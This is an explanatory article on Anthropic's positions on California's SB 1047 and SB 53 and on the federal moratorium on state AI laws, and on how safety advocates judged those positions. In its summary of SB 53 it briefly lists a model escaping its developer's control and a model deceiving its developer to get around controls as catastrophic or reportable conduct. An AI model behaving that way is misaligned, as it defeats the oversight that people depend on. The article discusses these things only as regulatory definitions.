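# How the AI Safety Community Has Judged Anthropic's Policy Positions Since SB 1047

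## What happened over SB 1047, and why did it shape later judgments of Anthropic?

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco that makes the Claude models. It is a frontier developer, meaning it trains models at or near the limit of current capability. Dario Amodei, its co-founder and chief executive, previously worked on the early GPT models at OpenAI. Anthropic's stock rose sharply on 30 November 2026, the day Amodei shared an essay calling for federal regulation of the industry, according to *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations* (Nitzberg, 2026).

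Since 2024, Anthropic has taken positions on several American AI laws and proposals. It asked for changes to a California safety bill, SB 1047, and later endorsed a milder one, SB 53. It opposed a federal ban on state AI laws, argued for limits on chip exports, and drafted its own federal legislation. The AI safety community has followed these positions most closely. It consists of researchers, advocates, writers and forum participants whose main concern is catastrophic risk from advanced AI.

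The AI safety community had a particular reason to track Anthropic's policy positions. A company that thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic needs to explain why it is building the technology. Many in the community thought the reason was that a safety-minded company at the frontier can win better rules than it could from outside. One participant on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with this community, took that to be Anthropic's whole reason for existing. Amodei has made a related argument that training and releasing models teaches a company how a bill would work in practice, including any perverse incentives. If influence over policy is part of the justification for building advanced AI, how the company uses that influence matters more than it would for an ordinary firm. SB 1047 was an early and very public chance to see how Anthropic would use it.

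### State law, federal law and preemption

Much of American AI policy is a dispute over whether the federal government or the states should make the rules. Congress can pass a law that overrides state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. A federal law can set a floor, which leaves states free to be stricter, or a ceiling that bars them from going further.

The July 2024 version of SB 1047 gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, and Anthropic wanted 15 days. If Congress set a 15-day deadline as a floor, California could still require reports within 72 hours, and a company that reported on the tenth day would break California law. If the deadline were a ceiling, California could not require faster reporting, and the same company would be within the law. A safety advocate might therefore support the same federal deadline as a floor and oppose it as a ceiling.

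Congress is debating whether federal AI rules should override state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan produced a draft in June 2026 that would do so for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 1047, won a seat in Congress in November 2026. He opposes broad preemption because he sees states as places to test policy, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026). Amodei took a similar position in December 2026, writing that federal rules should mainly set a minimum standard that states can exceed.

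### The bill and the two letters

Wiener wrote SB 1047 with three sponsoring groups: the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation; Encode Justice, a youth movement; and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive nonprofit. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten that relies on anonymous supporters of the bill, credits the three groups with much of the bill's content. So the safety community had helped write the bill that Anthropic then tried to change.

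The bill covered models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, a developer would have had to set up a governance programme before training began. Once the model was finished, the developer would have had to assess its risks, subject to an outside audit, before using or releasing it. The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to know who their customers were and be able to shut down a training run, and it gave employees whistleblower protection. A new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, would have overseen the system. Its duties included reviewing developers' annual certification reports, according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis.

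Each developer's plan, called a safety and security protocol, had to meet a standard. For instance, testing had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not cause a catastrophe, which the bill defined as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. If a protocol fell short, the state could sue for large penalties before anyone was harmed. Participants called this pre-harm enforcement, and most of the dispute with Anthropic was about it.

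On 23 July Anthropic (2024) sent the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee a letter headed "Support if Amended", signed by Hank Dempsey, its state policy lead. The company did not support the bill as it stood, but promised to do so if the legislature adopted all of its amendments. If the legislature adopted only some, Anthropic might or might not support the result.

Under Anthropic's version, a developer would have to publish a protocol but could decide what went into it. The state could step in before any harm occurred only if the developer failed to write, publish or follow a protocol, made false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the quality of the protocol in judging whether the developer had taken reasonable care. A developer with a poor protocol could share liability even if somebody else had misused the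 model. Anthropic's version would also eliminate the Frontier Model Division.

This part of the proposal made developers liable for outcomes but let them choose their own safety methods. Dempsey argued for this approach because nobody yet knew which practices worked, and a regulator with no experience of building frontier models might write the wrong ones into law. Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting the company's own safety framework, and they found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product. Dempsey also argued that developers have a duty to try to prevent misuse because they can train a model to refuse, whereas no court would blame a laptop maker for an attack that a terrorist planned on its machine, since the maker could not have prevented it.

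The weakness of a liability rule is that it applies only after the harm is done, and no company can really pay for mass casualties. It also deters only developers that believe in the risk. Dempsey acknowledged that sceptics could choose, at their own peril, not to guard against dangers they did not believe in, but their choice would also endanger other people.

Some of the smaller requests seem aimed more at making compliance easier for Anthropic. Besides the longer reporting deadline, it wanted whistleblower protection to exclude contractors and to cover only reports of false statements or breaches of the protocol. It wanted the remedy of deleting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) changed to locking them away securely. It also wanted to remove the know-your-customer duty for cloud companies, arguing that it duplicated federal rules. Critics later pointed out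 that Amazon, a large cloud provider, had invested in Anthropic.

In mid-August the Appropriations Committee passed an amended bill. It eliminated the Frontier Model Division and gave some of the division's powers to the state's Government Operations Agency, including the power to set binding requirements for private auditors. It also greatly narrowed pre-harm enforcement, though the attorney general could still ask a court to stop a developer before harm occurred. The amended bill kept the customer checks, the short reporting deadline and the broad whistleblower rules.

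On 21 August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the new text was halfway between the original bill and Anthropic's own version, and that "its benefits likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic was "not certain of this" (Anthropic 2024). He said the bill would require every covered company to have a protocol and be honest about it, reward good protocols through its liability rules, and give developers a reason to invest in the science of reducing risk. He thought the compliance burden was feasible but still worried that auditors and the attorney general might overreach. He granted that national security risks were in theory a matter for the federal government, but doubted that Congress would act in time. He also thought the bill's backers had ignored the burdens of its less essential provisions until very late, and so had made unnecessary enemies for it.

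In his letter to Newsom, Amodei listed the pros and cons of SB 1047 and came out mildly in favour, but he never asked Newsom to sign it. People have since read the letter as anything from an endorsement to a sign of indifference.

The bill passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, saying that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, an account by the bill's supporters, rejects that explanation and points instead to wealthy technology investors with influence over the governor, above all the donor Ron Conway. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) concluded that people on both sides had treated innovation and safety as a straight trade-off when the task was to balance them.

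### How the safety community took it

The July letter caused most of the anger. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum asked for the best possible defence of it, having not yet heard anyone in the safety community defend it. Another alleged that Anthropic, like other companies, opposed regulation more firmly in private than in public. This commenter had heard so from a few people in Washington and the European Union, who declined to let their accounts of particular meetings be published. Someone else in the thread had heard similar things, but this adds little evidence because both rumours may come from the same few people. The allegation could be true, but no named witness or document supports it.

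Vox, the American news site, brought the criticism to a wider audience, charging that Anthropic wanted the government to do nothing until something had already gone terribly wrong. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, told Vox that this was like forbidding the drug regulator to require clinical trials. The comparison is fair on the central point, because under Anthropic's July proposal no official could have rejected a protocol as too weak before a model's release. But the charge is overstated, because the proposal did let the state act early against missing protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks.

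Tegmark also accused Anthropic of framing its amendments to fall under the jurisdiction of every committee in the legislature, so that each would get another chance to kill the bill. One forum participant thought this was worth investigating and potentially very bad. Whatever Anthropic intended, no committee killed the bill. It left Appropriations about three weeks after the letter and then passed both houses comfortably.

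A writer on LessWrong, another forum central to this community, criticized Anthropic's public conduct more broadly. The writer complained that its spokespeople kept warning about overregulation, that it had joined TechNet, a trade group that opposed SB 1047, and that its policy team seemed to want little beyond voluntary commitments and optional testing. The writer did credit Amodei for his 2023 Senate testimony, which had called for mandatory standards before deployment.

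Opinion varied more on the forums than in the headlines. One reader of the Vox article rejected its thesis, arguing that Anthropic behaved much better than a purely selfish company would, but agreed that its policy advocacy seemed bad. Another commenter questioned whether Anthropic was simply acting in its own interest, since it was perhaps better placed than any rival to comply with SB 1047 and a strict law might therefore have helped its business.

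The best of these exchanges concerned the regulator. On a charitable reading, Anthropic feared that the agency would issue bad guidance. The reply was that companies would remain free to do more than the guidance asked, so bad guidance would waste some effort, while good guidance could prevent a disaster. The writer guessed, without a calculation, that even a 20 to 40 per cent chance of good guidance would make the agency worth having. That is a serious argument, but it leaves out one risk. *Guide to SB 1047*, a LessWrong discussion of the bill, records warnings from the economist Tyler Cowen and the policy writer Dean Ball that a new regulator looks for more things to regulate. An agency that starts policing ordinary speech or products does more harm than one that only wastes companies' effort, and it discredits the cause it was created for.

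Others assessed the bill without discussing Anthropic. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, focuses on the bill's details. For example, a developer behind the frontier could not claim an exemption before training started, which would raise costs for some companies. This made the writer less sure of the bill, though still inclined to think it a net benefit.

The August letter softened some people's views of Anthropic. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* describes the company as wavering over an earlier version of the bill, then supporting it once Wiener had taken its feedback into account. But the July letter has influenced opinion for longer. In 2026 Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* urged Anthropic to push harder for binding rules and not to water down bills as it had done before. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill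 after a safety backlash*, reported that when Anthropic's draft federal bill leaked that October, advocates objected that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. This renewed the dispute over enforcement before harm occurs, and by then each side had a settled view of the other.

### Amodei's account, two years on

Amodei gave his own account in December 2026, in a long post on X replying to an advocate who had accused Anthropic of inconsistency. *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, includes the complete text in translation, so the meaning is more reliable than the exact wording.

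He described SB 1047 as a formative experience. Anthropic had quickly concluded that Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was neutral or supportive, and that Anthropic did not yet count as large. It had also concluded that all the large companies detested the bill, far more than they disliked legislation in general. Amodei was fairly sure that the original bill never had a chance of becoming law, so Anthropic looked for a compromise.

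Amodei says he spent many hours a day on the bill for several weeks while running a company of 500 people. He read it repeatedly, asked other companies what worried them, and studied sceptics such as Ball. He sketched several alternative designs, discussed them with Wiener's side, and wrote most of the July letter. Anthropic then tried to persuade the industry to drop its opposition, and he thinks it nearly succeeded, but the other companies found even the amended bill too strict. Anthropic published its cautious letter of support anyway, and Amodei called the governor to repeat the message.

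He wrote that an investor threatened the company for not opposing the bill outright, and that the safety community also attacked it for its stance. He believes many of those critics did not understand the bill's real political position. He also argued that by pushing too strong a bill and making it a partisan cause on social media, advocates had unintentionally helped build the anti-regulation coalition that dominated 2025 and 2026.

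The public record supports parts of this. Large companies did oppose the bill. A Reuters report in ThePrint mentions letters of concern from Google and Meta, and OpenAI's view that AI regulation was a federal matter. "All" is slightly too strong if Elon Musk's xAI, which backed the bill, counts as a large company. The amendments also failed to win over opponents. On 19 August, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) told the Assembly's speaker that substantial problems remained, and three days later the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) urged Newsom to veto the bill.

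It is hard to say whether the original bill would have failed, because nobody tested it. The veto is decent indirect evidence that it would have. A governor who rejected the milder text would hardly have signed the stricter one, and his stated objection, that the bill ignored smaller models, applied to both. But the veto is also a problem for Amodei, because the compromise failed too. If the bill was going to fail anyway, a critic can say, Anthropic helped remove the regulator from it and got nothing in return. Amodei would have to answer that a large company might have come to support the bill. None did, so his theory of how to pass it remains untested.

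The evidence is mixed on whether advocates misread the politics. They had some reason for optimism, with large majorities in both houses and a poll, worded jointly by supporters and opponents, that showed Californians in favour by 62 to 25. But in their own post-mortem, they concede that the winners had spent decades cultivating political influence while the safety movement had barely existed that long, which is close to what Amodei says. There is much less evidence for his charge that they helped create the opposing coalition. Investors such as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz fought the bill ferociously for their own reasons. Amodei did make a milder form of the complaint in August 2024, so he did not invent it afterwards.

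Anthropic's description of its position on SB 1047 has changed over time. In July 2024 it did not support the bill; in August it thought the benefits probably outweighed the costs. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, it cited lessons from SB 1047 and criticized that bill's prescriptive technical mandates. In August 2026 Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had been "ambivalent" about SB 1047, and four months later he described its August 2024 letter as cautious support. The letter's text supports either reading, but "ambivalent" fits it better. In the August 2026 post he also recalled objecting to the bill's low cost threshold, but the July 2024 letter kept the $100 million figure as a starting point and asked only that an agency be able to raise it later.

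The rest happened in private, and Amodei is the only source for the telephone call, the weeks of drafting, the approaches to other companies and the investor's threat. He is at least a named source, unlike those behind the forum allegations about private lobbying, but he also has the most at stake in being believed.

### Telling merit from default

In this episode, some people judged positions on the merits, asking what each would do compared with the realistic alternatives. Others gave credit by default, approving of a position because a company they trusted had taken it. Distrust can also work by default, when people oppose a position because they distrust the company behind it. The four questions below, which come from this reference rather than from anyone in the dispute, are meant to distinguish judgments on the merits from judgments by default.

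1. Did the assessor examine the text? Anyone who had read the July letter closely would have known that it left the state some power to act before harm.
2. Did the assessor compare the position with the realistic alternative? For SB 1047 that means a bill Newsom might have signed, and it is still unclear whether one existed.
3. Did the assessor weigh Anthropic's interest? The company was editing a law that it would have to obey. That is a reason to look hard at a request for 15 days instead of 72 hours, though it does not settle which deadline is wiser.
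4. Did the assessor change view when the facts changed? Between July and September 2024 the bill changed and so did Anthropic's verdict on it. The supporters who spoke to Astral Codex Ten took notice, and were if anything generous, since they counted as support a letter that never asked the governor to sign.

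## Did Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 deserve the credit it received?

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts what a better law would look like. Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on some of the recommendations in their June 2025 report, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. Anthropic had endorsed the bill three weeks earlier, the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. How much credit the endorsement deserves depends on how much the law does and whether Anthropic helped strengthen or weaken the bill.

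### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which it defines as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025). Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Most of the duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

It is hard to say which companies SB 53 covers. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only xAI and OpenAI as publicly known to have crossed the computing threshold as of January 2026, and only OpenAI as a known large developer. The lists probably differ because companies publish so little about their training runs. Anthropic described SB 53 as a bill that would govern developers like itself.

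The law is about catastrophic risk, which has a narrow definition. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few specific things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
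- carry out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that people could find elsewhere in similar form and from the federal government's lawful activity. The Institute for Law & AI points out that it also excludes cyberattacks directed by a human, however large.

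A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it weighs both before releasing a model, and how it protects the model's weights from theft. With each new model, it must publish a transparency report summarising its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.

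Any frontier developer, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident require harm to have already happened. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

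The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The law penalises a developer for failing to publish a required document, making misleading statements, failing to report an incident or breaking its own framework. It sets no penalty for a catastrophe itself, and it leaves people's existing rights to sue in place. The San Francisco Public Press mistakenly treated the $1 million as the fine for causing a mass-casualty event, and calculated that this came to $20,000 per life. The $10 million figure in some coverage comes from an earlier draft.

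The penalty clause also applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that lied about its model's risks would break the law but would not face this fine.

### One dangerous model under two laws

Suppose a large developer has spent $200 million on the computing power to train a model. Shortly before release, its testers find that the model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, though nobody has been harmed.

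Under SB 1047, before training the model, the developer would have needed a safety protocol and a way to shut it down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could materially enable a catastrophe, keep the results and make reasonable efforts to put safeguards in place. If the risk was still unreasonable, it could not have released the model. An outside auditor would have checked its compliance, and the attorney general could have demanded unredacted records and gone to court. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) puts the penalties at up to 10 per cent of the model's computing cost for a first offence and 30 per cent for a repeat, which for this model would be $20 million and $60 million. These penalties would have applied only if the model had caused harm or posed an imminent risk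 to public safety.

Under SB 53, whether the developer can release a model with this capability depends on what it has promised. If its framework commits it to holding back any such model until certain safeguards work, it must do so, and the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million if it doesn't. If the framework allows release with a filter on biology questions, the developer can release the model that way, and no official has to agree that the filter is good enough.

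The discovery would not count as a critical safety incident, because nobody has been harmed and the model has not deceived anyone. The public would learn of it from the transparency report, which the developer can publish on the day of release and can redact to protect public safety. A member of the safety team who thought the release was dangerous could report this to the attorney general and would be protected from retaliation. But the Institute for Law & AI doubts that the attorney general could do much with such a report unless the developer had broken a law.

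The developer could also change its promise, since SB 53 lets a company revise its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. On a plain reading, a company could weaken its framework, release the model the next day and explain the change a few weeks later. The law relies heavily on the embarrassment this would cause.

SB 1047 would have let the state enforce its own standard, while SB 53 lets it enforce the standard each company sets for itself. SB 53's approach is close to Anthropic's July 2024 proposal, but it leaves out the added liability for developers with poor protocols.

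### The endorsement

Anthropic gave two main reasons for endorsing SB 53 on 8 September. It said the bill put the working group's principle of "trust but verify" into practice through disclosure. It also argued that without a law, companies with increasingly powerful models would be tempted to cut back their safety work and disclosures to compete.

Anthropic said it preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but that AI would keep advancing before Washington agreed on any. It also said that the bill's computing threshold might miss some powerful models, that developers should have to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and that regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology changed.

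Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while the outcome was still open, but only once it could read a nearly final text. The last amendments came on 5 September, three days before the endorsement. The Assembly passed the bill on 12 September, and the Senate gave its final approval the next day by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). An endorsement in July would have backed a stronger bill at a time when companies were pressing to weaken it.

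Much of the industry opposed SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Consumer Technology Association among the opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and TechNet, a trade group that Anthropic had joined, opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it further. They wanted 60 days to fix violations before any penalty, and they objected to exempting small developers, arguing that a small company could also build a dangerous model.

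The San Francisco Public Press found that Anthropic was the only company in the industry to support SB 53 publicly. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat any company that followed federal or international frameworks as complying with state law, Google took no public position, and Meta launched a political action committee to resist regulation.

### The case for the law, and the case against

Much of the safety community supported SB 53. Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored it, and its other supporters included the Future of Life Institute, Redwood Research and The Midas Project, which campaigns for accountability at AI companies. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project told the San Francisco Public Press that nobody really knows yet what harms AI will cause, so a law that produces evidence can guide later, stricter ones. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future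 of Life Institute thought even a small fine was useful, because without one companies would have no reason to comply.

Later events give some support to the sponsors' hope that SB 53 would lead to more. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* (May 2026) quoted Scott Wisor, also of the Secure AI Project, who argued that existing strong state laws give advocates more leverage in negotiations over federal preemption. A federal bill that offers only transparency is less attractive to people who already have it in California.

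One common complaint is that SB 53 merely wrote down what Anthropic was already doing. Anthropic acknowledged in its endorsement that the requirements would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed, and Senator Scott Wiener's office said that the bill codified voluntary commitments to create a level playing field. Anthropic therefore gave up little by endorsing the bill, but that doesn't make the law useless. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* noted that companies would have to follow their published policies, at a time when some seemed to ignore their voluntary commitments. The state could now also penalise Anthropic for breaking its own safety framework.

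Anthropic had little to lose by endorsing SB 53. It already published detailed safety reports, so it would gain if its rivals had to do the same. Because the endorsement served both Anthropic's commercial interest and the public interest, observers can't tell from it which of the two motivated the company.

The law's weakness is harder to dispute. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just over the threshold, and a much smaller share for the largest companies. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that works on surveillance and transparency, said that if this were the only AI safety law California ever signed, it would be "nowhere near good enough". Wiener called the bill "light touch", although he meant it as a recommendation.

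### Who weakened the bill?

SB 53 was stronger in July 2025 than when it was signed. A California State Assembly committee had added a requirement for annual third-party audits, starting in 2030 so that the young auditing industry had time to grow. Most of the cuts to the bill came between 29 August and 5 September. The table draws on the September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the signed text, and reporting by the San Francisco Public Press.

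| | Before the late amendments | As signed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | Not required |
| Revenue threshold for large developers | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it could create safety risks | Reportable only after death or injury |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No |
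| Changing which developers the law covers | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, with advice from a state department |

The amendments also stopped cities and counties from regulating catastrophic risks from frontier developers. But at least one change strengthened the bill by lowering the casualty threshold for a catastrophe from 100 people to 50.

The change on stolen weights matters a good deal for safety because, as Woodside explained, somebody with full control of a model can train its safeguards away. A warning would therefore be most useful when the theft happens, but SB 53 lets the company stay silent until somebody is hurt.

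The whistleblower changes drew the most criticism. A San Francisco Public Press investigation in December 2025 found that earlier drafts had covered any employee, contractor, board member or officer. The final text gives its new protection only to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers in technology cases, called the narrowing concerning. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomed the secure reporting channels but thought the protections fell short.

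Some of this criticism goes too far. The Public Press's comparison chart lists SB 53 as giving no protection before harm occurs. But the law protects safety staff who have reasonable cause to believe that their company poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and they can have that belief well before anything goes wrong. The Institute for Law & AI adds that existing California law protects any employee, including an engineer outside the safety team, who reports a violation of SB 53, such as a misleading statement or a company's failure to follow its own framework.

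The better criticism is that the law's whistleblower protections are too narrow. A safety researcher who expected a model to kill 49 people would not meet the threshold, and the protections exclude contractors, who often do the testing that reveals such dangers. The Institute for Law & AI also notes that the state's fine for retaliating against a whistleblower is only $10,000, though the employee can sue for damages as well.

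It is unclear whether Anthropic had any part in this. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm whistleblowers could do to their reputations and trade secrets, but he did not say which companies. Wiener's spokesman, Erik Mebust, said that Anthropic had given "technical assistance" and that the senator had held discussions with TechNet. Anthropic had also hired a lobbying firm in Sacramento. Wiener's office declined to say who had asked for particular edits, and the Senate Rules Committee withheld any direct communications with the senator.

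Anthropic's record gives some reason to suspect that it asked for SB 53's whistleblower protections to be narrowed. In 2024 it had asked for SB 1047's protections to exclude contractors, and SB 53 ended up excluding them. But Anthropic had wanted to protect only reports of false statements and breaches of the protocol, and the signed law also protects reports of catastrophic danger where nobody has broken a rule. TechNet and its allies had a stronger apparent motive, since they told the legislature that California didn't need special whistleblower rules for AI at all. Anthropic had the access to ask for the change and had once wanted part of it, but there is no public evidence that it asked.

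### Did Anthropic want a stronger law?

Amodei addressed the charge of weakness in the December 2026 post that 凤凰网 translated. He wrote that Anthropic had wanted the strongest bill it could get and had earlier prepared a stronger draft, which was used in writing SB 53. He said Wiener had to compromise so that at least one large company besides Anthropic would support the bill or stay neutral. He added that Anthropic had been clear at the time that SB 53 was only a beginning.

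The last of these claims is easy to confirm, because the endorsement says that the law should be built upon and lists how.

Amodei's account of who forced the compromise has decent support. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the bill was narrowed "to address opposition concerns", and its records list Anthropic only as a supporter. The signed law also lets the state accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own if they are at least as strict, which grants a small part of what OpenAI wanted. After the signing, CPO Magazine, a trade publication, described OpenAI as embracing the law and Meta as at least not obstructing it. But the governor's office could also have demanded most of the cuts, since Mebust listed it among the participants in the talks.

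There is less evidence for the stronger draft. Neither Wiener's office nor the sponsors mentioned one when they spoke to the Public Press about the amendments. "Technical assistance" could equally mean a draft or a few comments on definitions.

The best support for Amodei is the three improvements that Anthropic requested on 8 September. Three days earlier, the amendments had excluded models below the computing threshold, simplified the disclosures and removed the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covered. Anthropic asked for changes in the opposite direction on all three. If it had lobbied for those cuts, it would have had little reason to draw attention to them. But the endorsement doesn't mention the audits, the fines or the contractors, and it describes the whistleblower protections as "clear". If Anthropic fought for those provisions in private, it didn't publicly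 acknowledge losing them.

Amodei's own account also implies that Anthropic's endorsement helped less than its prominence suggests. If the bill needed a second large company to stop opposing it, then the endorsement was not enough to pass it, and the concessions to other companies were much of the reason it passed.

On this evidence, Anthropic deserves moderate credit for publicly supporting a useful law while its trade association opposed it and its main competitors would not endorse it. It does not deserve credit for the law's strength without better evidence about the earlier draft, or blame for the whistleblower cuts without evidence that it asked for them.

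### How the assessors did

The four questions asked about the SB 1047 dispute apply here too.

The Institute for Law & AI gave the best analysis of SB 53's text, finding protections that journalists had missed and gaps that the law's supporters rarely mention. But it measured SB 53 against an ideal whistleblower law, for which nobody had the legislative votes or the governor's signature. The San Francisco Public Press mainly compared SB 53 with SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed, and with the rules for industries such as aviation and rail. Those comparisons show that SB 53 is weak, but not that California could have enacted a stronger law in 2025.

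The realistic alternative was the July version, and it is unclear whether Newsom would have signed it. His working group had recommended third-party assessment and broad whistleblower protection, so he would have had trouble calling either extreme. New York's legislature had also passed a stricter bill that summer. But he had vetoed SB 1047 a year earlier after heavy industry pressure, and the sponsors had good reason to fear a second veto. Woodside's argument for a law that gathers evidence at least accounts for that risk, although as a sponsor he had a stake in defending the result.

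Oakland Privacy had backed an early draft partly for its broad whistleblower rules. Rosenberg clearly changed position when the text changed, and said openly that the final version was disappointing. Yet Oakland Privacy and the Signals Network still appear on the committee's September list of supporters. The committee itself warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the amendments, so the length of the list is poor evidence that the safety community approved of the final bill.

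Hardly any of these assessors weighed Anthropic's own interest, mostly because they were judging the law and not the company. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection came closest to giving the endorsement credit because it came from Anthropic. More than fifty organisations supported SB 53, but the committee quoted only Anthropic's letter of support. Singling it out was reasonable, because a company that will have to obey a law can tell legislators that compliance is feasible, which a safety group cannot. But if the company most willing to be regulated finds the law easy to follow, the law may not require very much.

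## What did Anthropic oppose when it opposed a federal moratorium on state AI laws?

In May 2025, while California was still working on SB 53, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Anthropic opposed this moratorium, which put it at odds with the White House and much of its industry. It objected specifically to preemption without a federal standard. Amodei wrote at the time that state laws could give way once a national transparency rule existed. Anthropic has kept a version of that condition since, though by June 2026 it was asking Congress for much more in return for preemption.

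### The ban and the money

On 13 May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the moratorium as part of the Republican budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill. The text published by the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214, after exempting state laws that impose criminal penalties, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

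States could still have passed AI laws, but they would have had little reason to without the power to enforce them. In *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, Maria Cantwell (2025), the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, listed what was at stake: Colorado's rules against algorithmic discrimination, Utah's requirement that businesses disclose when a customer is dealing with an AI, local bans on rent-setting algorithms, and the right of consumers in 17 states to opt out of automated profiling. None of these laws was about catastrophic risk. For the safety community, the moratorium's main harm would have been to laws that states had not yet passed, such as SB 53.

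The Senate could pass the budget bill by a simple majority, but its Byrd Rule keeps provisions that are mainly about other policy out of such bills. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of federal funding. His version offered states $500 million in new grants through BEAD, a programme that extends broadband to places that lack it. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* explained that a state that took any of this money would have had to stop enforcing its AI laws and would have put at risk its share of the programme's existing $42.5 billion.

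Montana and New York were due similar amounts from BEAD, but Obsolete estimated that Montana's equalled 22 per cent of its state budget and New York's only 0.3 per cent. Cruz's final text would therefore have put the most pressure on poorer rural states. California could have turned down the new money and kept its laws, so for frontier AI this was a much weaker ban than the one the House had passed.

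Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, briefly agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exemptions for child safety and for people's rights over their own voice and likeness. The deal collapsed during the final night of voting, and Blackburn joined Cantwell in proposing an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate passed the amendment on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against (Inside Privacy, *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*).

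That number exaggerates how unpopular the moratorium was. Cruz himself voted to remove it, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025). The contest had been over a handful of Republicans, because Democrats were expected to vote together and four Republican votes were then enough to pass an amendment. Once Blackburn had switched, the others probably saw no point in defending a provision that had already lost.

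### Amodei's essay, claim by claim

Amodei published his essay in the New York Times on 5 June 2025, the day Senate Republicans released their version of the moratorium. The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* reported the essay's argument at length.

He began by calling the moratorium's motives understandable, since inconsistent state laws could burden companies and weaken the country against China. This was generous, because when Obsolete asked supporters of the moratorium for state AI laws that a company could not obey at the same time, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian group, cited 57 different definitions of AI in state legislation but produced no two laws that contradicted each other. The worry has some basis, since varying rules cost money to follow, but a company can usually deal with them by following the strictest one.

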